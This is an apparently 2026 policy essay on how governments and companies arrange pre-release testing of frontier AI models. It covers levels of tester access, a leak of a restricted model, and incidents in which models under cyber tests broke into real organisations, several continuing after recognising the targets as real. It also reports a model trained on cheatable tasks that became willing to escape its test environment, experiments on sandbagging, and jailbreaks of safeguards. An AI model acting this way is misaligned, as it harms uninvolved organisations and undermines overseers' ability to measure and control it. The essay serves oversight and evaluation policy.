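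To measure the delay, companies would also have to record the launch date they had planned before testing began. They would probably not want to announce that date in advance, since rivals could use it, but they could publish it a few months after the release. The difference between the planned and actual dates, with an explanation of any other causes of delay, would show how long testing had delayed the release.

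## How much access testers need and what it puts at risk

What testers can learn in 30 days depends on what the company lets them do with the model. Someone who can only type questions into the finished product will learn less than someone who can switch off its safeguards, read its reasoning or train it further. But each of these extra kinds of access also gives outsiders more to leak or misuse, so companies have a security argument for limiting access. In 2026 a leak and several test accidents gave them real examples. Most of these involved companies and their contractors, not government testers, and the accidents had little to do with stolen secrets.

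### From the finished product to the weights

The most limited access is to the product as customers will get it. Testers send requests and read the replies to learn what the public could get out of the model and how well its safeguards work. CAISI found the two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent while attacking the public version. Testers who get access before launch could leak the model's abilities and release date. A confidentiality agreement covers most of that risk, and a company that hosts the model can close a tester's account at any time.

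Ordinary customers face limits on how much they can ask and how long the model will work on a task. Testers who face the same limits may conclude that a model can't do something when it has only reached a limit. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the cap on computing changed the measured capability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be progressing. Higher limits reveal no new company secrets, but they use more of the company's computing time and make a stolen testing account more useful to a thief. Companies can reduce the risk from theft by giving higher limits only to named testers.

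Testers need safeguards-off access to measure a model's underlying capability. A company may switch off only the classifiers, separate filters that check requests and replies, and leave in place the refusals it trained into the model. Or it may supply a "helpful-only" version that also lacks the refusal training. The models in the accidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 had their safety training but no classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

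A model with its safeguards removed is dangerous if the wrong people gain access to it, even if they steal nothing else. To reduce this risk, a company can host the model on its own servers, approve each user by name and require a sealed test environment. These controls are harder to maintain when several agencies take part, as they can in CAISI's tests.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can help testers tell a mistake from a decision. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four test runs, and its reasoning showed that in each run it eventually recognised the system as real and carried on. Its actions alone would not have revealed that. Internal documents help testers decide where to look. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, recommends giving evaluators information about training, the company's own test results and known vulnerabilities, according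 to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

Rivals could train their own models on reasoning leaked from a company's model, and attackers could exploit a leaked list of unfixed flaws. Testers can read this material in a secure room without taking copies, and the company can ask for vetted testers. Confidentiality terms have to cover what testers remember as well as any copies they make.

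Testers who can retrain a model can find out how easily someone else could remove its safeguards or add a missing skill. This matters most when a company plans to publish the weights. Retraining can greatly change how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model the company deliberately trained in 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the retrained model was willing to break out of its test environment, attack other organisations and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The original model did not misbehave to the same degree.

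Retraining a model for a test can produce a more dangerous model than the one the company was protecting. The company can run the training on its own servers and delete the result, but then it may see the testers' data. A government that wants to know what a model could learn from secret weapons research will not want to send that research to a company.

Access to a model's weights is the deepest kind testers can have. It lets them study the model's internal activity, which may show that the model recognises a test even when its written reasoning does not, and use what they find to design stronger attacks. But if someone steals the weights, the company can't get them back. In spring 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold its weights, and giving copies to outside testers would work against that. Instead of receiving a copy, testers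 could send their analysis code to the company's servers and get back only the results, or work in a secure room on its premises. Open-weight models such as China's Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI assessed together in July 2026, don't pose this problem because their weights are already public.

Testers also have sensitive information to protect. In April 2026 AISI reported on an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. If a company hosted the model behind such an agent, those details could end up in the company's records.

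### What shallow tests miss

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made an influential early argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, testers see only what goes into a model and what comes out. Casper and colleagues argued that white-box access, which includes the weights and internal activity, lets testers attack the model more effectively, study more closely how it works and train it further. They also wanted testers to see documents about how the company had built and tested the model. They thought a combination of technical, physical and legal protections could keep the security risks low.

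*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access because it lets testers see how the actual system behaves, works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But the paper defends black-box access only as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when testers need more, so its position is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues wanted.

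In December 2025 AISI published an experiment on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. One team trained some models to hide their abilities. A second team tried ten detection methods but could not reliably tell these models from honest ones. Methods that relied on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. A little retraining recovered the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might also behave differently from the ones trained for this experiment.

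Shallow access misleads testers mainly when they find nothing. If they get a model to carry out a working attack, that result holds even if deeper access would reveal more. CAISI's findings on ChatGPT Agent and AISI's on GPT-6 Astra, which are among the most useful that governments have published, did not depend on having the weights. But when testers fail, the cause may be a small budget, a filter that blocked them or a model that performed below its ability. A company that wants to claim its model can't do something dangerous therefore needs to allow deeper testing than a company that acknowledges its model can.

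*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* likewise matches access to risk. Its lowest level of access might be enough for a minor update or a new model that poses little risk. For a full risk assessment under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies would probably have to provide checkpoints, other versions of the model and its written reasoning. The paper also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks the code covers. This is four weeks, close to the maximum in the American order.

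### The Mythos Preview leak

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to partners such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic told CBS News that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment and had found no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

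A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors reportedly gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that information from an earlier breach at another company, Mercor, helped the group find the model. The users reportedly gave it only simple tasks, such as building websites. The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели*, citing the BBC, reported that Raluca Saceanu, head of the cybersecurity company SmartTech, thought this was probably a misuse of legitimate access rather than a conventional hack.

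None of these accounts mentions stolen weights or a government tester. The leak still supports part of the security objection, because it shows that one person with valid credentials can give others access to a restricted model, and a government tester could do the same. But Anthropic already accepted that risk with its contractors and commercial partners, and a few vetted government testers would probably add little to it.

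### Accidents in the companies' tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. All six involved a test environment run by Irregular, the private security firm. None of the accidents that came to light that summer involved thieves.

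Four of the runs hit the same company, where Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and it got into a security company's infrastructure as a result. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

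Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected. Neither firm knew this, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding. Either could have found out by checking the connections or watching the tests more closely. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It later acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had ended.

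On 4 August OpenAI said that the same type of breakout had occurred in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models. Irregular told OpenAI that the problems were no longer active and that it had added safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The fault affected two customers, which points to a weakness at Irregular, although both had trusted the environment with models that lacked normal protections. Irregular argued that the discoveries showed the need for rigorous testing and promised a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

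Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed other organisations' systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that Meta has also disclosed incidents involving its coding model.

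Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. I find that hard to believe, since real organisations lost credentials and data, and the companies exposed themselves to claims from those organisations.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's accident happened between 25 and 28 July, while the institute was comparing two cyber ranges using seven models. Figures in its *Incident Report* (2026) show unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

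AISI was responsible for this incident, not a contractor. It had deliberately connected the models to the internet so they could download tools, and it had switched off their cyber classifiers. It had not told the models to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

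It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun up to three days before the alarm. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

AISI had some warning. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, it published its own finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, two days before AISI's trouble began, but did not publicly explain why until 30 July. Neither organisation mentions a private warning from Anthropic to AISI in its account of its incident. If there was none, AISI did not learn in time of a very good reason to disconnect its models from the internet, and an agreement to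 report test accidents to other testers within a day would help and take little effort.

### What the accidents changed

None of these events involved government testers leaking a company's secrets. That is only mildly reassuring, because such a leak might never become public. Giving testers access can also make a company more secure, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2025.

The accidents show that deeper access is not always more dangerous. They happened because models with their cyber safeguards off could reach the internet without close enough monitoring, which can occur even when testers have no access to weights or internal documents. Researchers who study a model's weights in a sealed room may put the public at less risk than a team with remote access to a model that has its safeguards off and can reach the internet.

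Anthropic soon restarted its internal cyber tests, but it kept outside tests of unreleased models on hold for several weeks. On 31 August it announced that the outside tests had resumed, as CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported. The halt could have lasted up to 39 days, longer than the window in the American order. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, so outside cyber testers may have had little time with it. The halt doesn't explain why AISI in particular missed that model, since comparable American organisations reportedly had it before the launch.

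Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. In their prompts, they should tell the model what it must not do, not just describe the environment. During the test, a monitor should follow the model's thinking, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

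AISI paused its own highest-risk cyber tests and made similar changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. It was ready to resume most testing by 1 October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions will use up part of any review window, especially the first time a team sets them up.

They may also make tests less realistic. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a safe simulation during the pause, but Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation. Anthropic will still consider internet access for tests that need it, if the company and the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the test's limits. This condition is sensible, but it gives Anthropic a say in how outsiders test its product. If Anthropic refuses a test on these grounds, the published results should disclose the refusal,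 or readers may assume the test found no problems.

One of Anthropic's new practices, monitoring a model's thinking, requires deeper access because testers need to see the model's written reasoning. A company that withholds this reasoning to protect its secrets also makes accidents harder to stop.

Anthropic has accepted much deeper access for an investigation of its own incidents. Its agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. The incidents gave Anthropic a strong reason to want a credible outside investigation, and it may not have such a strong reason before an ordinary launch. But the agreement shows that a company can give outsiders access to its records and staff despite confidentiality concerns. AISI or CAISI could ask for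 similar terms for a few named testers.

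## Whether access can rest on goodwill

AISI and its American counterpart can ask a company for any kind of access, and the company can refuse. Britain has relied on companies' goodwill since 2023. AISI has received many models before release and at least one important model late, but the government publishes too little to show how often each happens. The European Union has instead made access a legal duty. Its enforcement powers are only months old, but a dispute over Anthropic's Mythos models gives some evidence of how much they help.

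### Promises to Britain

In June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, described the offer as a way to support safety research.

Less than a year later, developers had not provided much of that access. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), from a British group that studies the social effects of data and AI, cited press reports that three of the four leading developers had not given AISI the access it had requested to their latest models. The count matches Politico's April 2024 report and probably comes from it, so it is not independent confirmation.

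Access then improved, and by October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a setback for the voluntary approach. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled it "experimental", and published no model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. It published a six-page card about three weeks later. In August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with 63 signatories from the UK's parliaments and assemblies.

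PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google of breaking commitments it made in Seoul, in particular its promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in testing. Google had refused to tell journalists whether AISI had tested the model. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to disclose which government agencies and other outsiders test each model and when.

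Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. A spokesperson said that Gemini 2.5 and its other models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*). That statement omitted the timing of the checks, but Google also said that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release.

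The lawmakers' complaint about disclosure is stronger than their complaint about testing. At Seoul, Google promised to explain what role governments play, if any, but it did not disclose AISI's role for months. It had agreed to outside testing only "as appropriate", so giving AISI the model late is harder to call a breach.

Another weakness is that companies may be able to define the terms of their own promises. If a company can label a public launch "experimental" and not count it as deployment, it can promise tests before deployment and still hold them weeks after people start using the model. It can also decide which models count. In 2025, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model".

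Google did better with Gemini 3 that November. TechRound reported that Google listed AISI among the groups that had checked the model. A parliamentary question in January was based on the premise that AISI had received access before release, and the minister who answered did not correct it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds that outside testers worked on "a similar earlier version", and that Google's own tests found no material change in capability between that version and the final one.

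In December, Google DeepMind went further and promised AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", according to the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*. Priority access does not guarantee access by a set date before launch, though. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025), Isaac and Larter of Google DeepMind wrote that the company had worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. Those models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which AISI received late.

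The lawmakers' letter came less than three months before Gemini 3 was released, so public embarrassment may have helped. But Google has not said so, and two releases by one company are weak evidence that embarrassment works.

### What the government won't disclose

The January 2026 question was whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same access to their latest models as Google had. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

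Declining to confirm a test is reasonable before a launch, because confirmation could reveal to rivals that a new model is close. After the launch there is much less to protect, and the government has named models when it had good news, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In May 2026, Narayan told the Commons that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models", according to the record on Westminster Brief. That could mean much less than testing the models, and four months earlier he had declined to give the information that would let anyone check.

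To measure compliance, outsiders would need to know how many models AISI asked for and how many it received before launch. The figure of 30 models provides neither. Ministers could publish the same total if AISI had asked for 32 models before release and received 30 in time, or if it had asked for 60 and received most of the 30 after launch. Goodwill would be working well in the first case and failing in the second.

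For now, the public hears about successful tests from the government and about refusals from leaks. AISI has its own reason to keep quiet about refusals, because a company it names as uncooperative may be even less willing to help with the next model. But if nobody hears about a refusal, the company faces no consequences for it.

### Two companies and one test

An example helps explain why voluntary access is fragile. Suppose companies A and B have similar models ready to sell, and a government asks each to wait 30 days for testing. The table gives each company's profit in millions of pounds. All the numbers are invented.

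| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 13 |
| A releases now | A earns 13, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If both companies release now, they split the market evenly, as they would if both waited, but each earns 2 less because untested flaws drive some customers away.

If B waits, A earns 13 by releasing now and 10 by waiting. If B releases now, A earns 8 by releasing too and 4 by waiting. So A does better by releasing now, whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore release and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless and both would prefer that everyone wait.

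Reputation can change the result. Suppose customers take business worth 5 away from any company that skips testing. A then earns only 8 from releasing now if B waits, and 3 if B releases, so A does better by waiting in both cases.

If the punishment is 3.5, A does best by doing what it expects B to do. If B waits, A earns 10 by waiting too and 9.5 by releasing first. If B releases, A earns 4.5 by following and 4 by waiting alone. Under these conditions, cooperation could last for years and then collapse after one company released without waiting.

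Customers can punish a company for skipping a test only if they find out. If they find out only half the time, a punishment of 5 falls to 2.5 on average, and releasing now is again the better choice whatever the other company does. The British government's silence about which companies gave access therefore weakens the incentive to give it, as well as leaving the public uninformed.

Companies also face the same choice again at the next launch. If A skips the test once and B never waits again, A gains 3 immediately and loses 2 at every later release, so it is behind after two more releases. The threat of B's retaliation is a stronger deterrent when launches are frequent. But B has to know that A skipped the test, which again depends on disclosure.

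A government can also pay companies to wait. A contract worth 5, open only to companies that submit to testing, would raise A's profit from waiting to 15 if B waits and 9 if B doesn't. Either way, A would earn more by waiting than by releasing. Washington has far more to offer in contracts than London does. But officials can withdraw a contract over something unrelated to testing, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that companies have reason to worry about this.

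A rule that binds both companies gives each of them 10. A company could therefore sensibly, and without hypocrisy, lobby for a legal duty to wait while declining to wait on its own. The rule has to cover both companies, because if it binds only A, then A earns 4 while B earns 13, and A would be better off with no rule.

AISI has received more models than this example would lead us to expect, probably because testing that overlaps with a company's own preparations adds little delay and can find flaws the company wants to fix. The example fits best when a company has finished its model and expects a rival to launch within days, and that is when AISI is likely to have most of its trouble getting access.

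### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. The strictest ones apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers must test these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies have extra time to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

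Enforcement normally starts with Article 91, which lets the Commission ask a developer for documents that show whether it is complying. If the information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Article 92, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission appoint outside experts and request access through an API (the interface that other software uses to reach a model) or other technical means, "including source code".

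That wording is broad, and the Commission has read it broadly. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, its draft of the detailed rules listed model weights, internal access and access to the computers that host the model. Each decision to demand access would have to specify what the company must provide and on what conditions. The Commission later issued the rules as an implementing regulation.

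Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a developer that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU.

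Even so, Article 92 does not entitle the Commission to test every new model before launch. The Commission can test a model only when the information it has is inadequate or there is a risk to investigate, and the article does not require companies to wait for its approval. Customers may have been using a model for months by the time the Commission has requested information, found it inadequate and demanded access.

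The EU's code of practice deals more directly with testing before release. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral have signed it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the signatories' promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test their models, in addition to the companies' own tests.

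According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code lets a company skip outside evaluation if others have already shown a comparable model to be safe enough, or if the company has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. Otherwise, it has to give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. That is deeper than much of the access companies have given voluntarily.

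But the evaluators don't have to work for a government. A company could hire a private firm, satisfy the code, and never show its model to AISI or any European agency before launch. The EU has gone further in imposing a legal duty to accept outside testing than in giving governments a right to do that testing.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, as the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some developers about security, outside evaluations and their monitoring of models already in use. According to Mondaq, it also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training content. Arab48 instead links the figure of more than 30 to replies about safety and security, which the Commission was still reviewing in October. The Commission has not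 named the companies, so outsiders in Europe, like those in Britain, cannot tell which ones are cooperating.

Lawyers describe the legal force of these requests differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and under other parts of the Act nobody has to answer a simple request. The title may matter little, because Mondaq's account of Article 101 suggests that a model developer could still be fined for ignoring one. Nobody has reported a refusal that would test this.

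On 11 September, after the summer's accidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told companies to get their models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. But the Commission was still building secure environments for its own tests of advanced models, as *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reported. Until it has those environments and people who know how to use them, a right to a model's weights is of limited use.

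### Europe's wait for Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to about 40 organisations. AISI was the only one outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). European regulators and banks were worried because the model could find flaws in their software and they had no way to examine it.

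By 7 May, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access. Regnier said that Anthropic had to be transparent and that access was beside the point, because the EU had laws for dealing with such risks. *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, adds that the Commission was signalling it could demand access to such models from August.

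That month OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being pressed. Regnier contrasted this with the slower talks with Anthropic, but he would not say whether the Commission had formally asked for access to Mythos. He gave no details of how the Commission would keep such a model secure, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had some reason to want those details before handing over its most dangerous model.

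In late May, Anthropic proposed giving the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and months of negotiation followed over the type and scope of access. Info.sk reported that one open question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. The American restrictions on foreign users in June complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), but it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

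ENISA got access to the model 39 days after the Commission's powers took effect, and the threat of a formal demand may well have sped this up. But Anthropic had made its offer before the powers existed, Washington had eased some of its restrictions over the summer, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement". The Commission has not announced that it used Article 92 to obtain the model.

AISI, which has no legal powers, had tested Mythos Preview five months earlier and Mythos 5 before its release. Britain had therefore gained more access through goodwill than the EU had through legislation until September, when neither got access to Mythos 5.1. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because its powers had only just begun, while AISI had spent more than two years building skills and relationships that made companies want to work with it.

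Even with more time, legal powers might not have helped, because the Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market and Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. AISI's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had it at release, and the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Keeping a model out of Europe reduces the risk from local customers, but someone elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital, and compulsory testing in one market does little to prevent that.

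### Calls for compulsion in Britain and America

Conservative and Labour governments in Britain have both moved towards binding rules on AI, but neither has passed any. In April 2024, officials under Sunak were drafting legislation on AI models, according to UC Today's *UK Government Drafts AI Model Regulations* (2024). Labour's manifesto that summer promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. By the following spring, a Labour source described the planned bill as "properly in the background", according to a Guardian report relayed by Computing's *IT Essentials*.

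The issue returned to the Commons in May 2026, when Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out that AISI's pre-release work had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that conversations about further policy were continuing. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the government's AI bill was, Narayan talked about the government's progress on an action plan for AI and economic growth.

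Grok is a poor example for Dodds's purpose. Compulsory access would have given AISI the model, but AISI concentrates on security risks, and a test for cyber attacks would not have revealed how people would use an image generator. To prevent harmful uses of the generator, Parliament would have to require tests of the finished product as well as access to the underlying model, and require xAI to act on the results.

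The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed something closer to this in 2024. It wanted Parliament to let AISI and other regulators demand models, training data and documentation, and block the release of products that appear too unsafe. Companies would have to accept this as a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. The institute compared the existing system to testing a new medicine by standards the manufacturer had set, and argued that testing means little unless a regulator can refuse approval.

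That last claim goes too far, because AISI's warning about GPT-6 Astra was useful to customers even though AISI could not stop the launch, and CAISI's findings led OpenAI to fix ChatGPT Agent. The case for compulsory access is stronger than the case for compulsory approval. A duty to give access would deal directly with the Gemini 2.5 Pro problem, and also with the two-company problem if it covered both companies. It would not require officials to decide whether each model is safe enough to sell, a judgment AISI has always declined to make.

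In the United States, only Congress could impose a general duty to accept testing, and by May 2026 it had not even made the Commerce Department's testing centre permanent. Some of Trump's allies want compulsory testing, so a federal law is less far-fetched than it was a few years ago, but Congress would still have to pass it over the objections of people like Sacks.

### The case against compulsion

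Compulsory testing could slow releases more than voluntary testing does. The public will blame a regulator for a disaster it failed to foresee but will rarely notice that a useful product arrived six weeks late, so the regulator has an incentive to ask for one more test. This objection is serious if companies need approval to launch. It is weaker if they only have to provide access by a fixed date and may then launch whether or not the testers have finished. The law would have to set that date carefully, because a company could meet a duty to provide access "before release" by handing over the model the night before launch.

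A statute is also slow to change. AISI rewrote its rules on internet access within weeks of its accident in July 2026, and a legislature would have taken much longer. The EU has tried to avoid this problem by keeping the Act general and putting the detail in the code of practice, which is easier to revise. The drawback is that the most specific promises about outside testing are in a document that companies can decline to sign, although those that decline must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

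Large companies can comply more easily than small ones. If each evaluation costs a developer €2 million in staff time and computing (an invented figure), that is 0.01% of annual turnover for a company that takes in €20 billion and 5% for one that takes in €40 million. The small company may give up on building advanced models or sell itself to a large one, leaving the public dependent on fewer developers.

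The EU limits this problem by reserving its strictest duties for models with systemic risk, which few small companies can afford to build. It rightly includes open-weight models in that category, since their release is the hardest to reverse. The code's exemption for companies that can't find evaluators also helps small developers, but a company that doesn't want to be tested might not search very hard. The Commission's first few decisions about what counts as a reasonable effort will matter more than the code's wording.

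I worry most that companies will become less candid with testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have told government testers about unreleased models, unusual configurations and weaknesses in their own defences, partly because the testers could help them but could not punish them. A company that faces a fine for a misleading answer will send its answers through lawyers first. Mondaq already advises developers to put their replies to the Commission through "thorough internal review and verification". That advice is sensible, but such review also removes an engineer's offhand remark about a strange test result, which might have been the most useful thing the testers heard that week.

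Voluntary arrangements don't guarantee candour. Google, for example, would not say whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. A law could set a minimum level of access, such as a near-final model, a version without safeguards and a fixed number of days for testing, and leave companies free to share more by agreement. Britain could also let AISI go on testing and give a separate regulator the power to demand access, so that companies would not be sharing information with the body that might fine them.

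AISI may learn of something dangerous that a company refuses to fix. If it tells the regulator, companies will soon be as careful with AISI as they would be with the regulator. If it doesn't, the regulator won't know that it should use its power to act. Parliament could allow AISI to pass on only the gravest findings, but it would have to define in advance which findings qualify.

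## What governments do with the access they get

Companies will be candid with testers only if they trust what the government does with the results. Testers measure what a model can do, and somebody else may then decide who can use it. GPT-5.5, for example, finished a cyber range in 2 of 10 attempts, and a careful tester in another country should get a similar figure. Two governments that agree on that figure could still disagree about whether foreigners or the public should have such a model, because the decision also depends on what defenders would lose without it, what rival models already offer and how much risk officials will accept.

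Britain's AISI tests models but does not decide whether they can be released. The United States formally had the same separation, since CAISI could not block a release. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports of sensitive technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. He withdrew the controls after a review in which CAISI tested the safeguards.

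### Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day it gave a small number of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the US government about the release date several times and officials had not objected.

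AISI may have found narrower weaknesses. In the Lords debate of 16 June, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards before launch, including some that could yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models but did not comment on the alleged findings. If the peer was right, AISI identified a risk but could only advise on it. The American government, by contrast, acted forcefully on a finding that many experts thought was minor.

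### From a phone call to a ban

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the ban to Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found a way to get information from Fable 5 that its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about every company's frontier models.

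Amazon's report may have been less accidental than this account suggests. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

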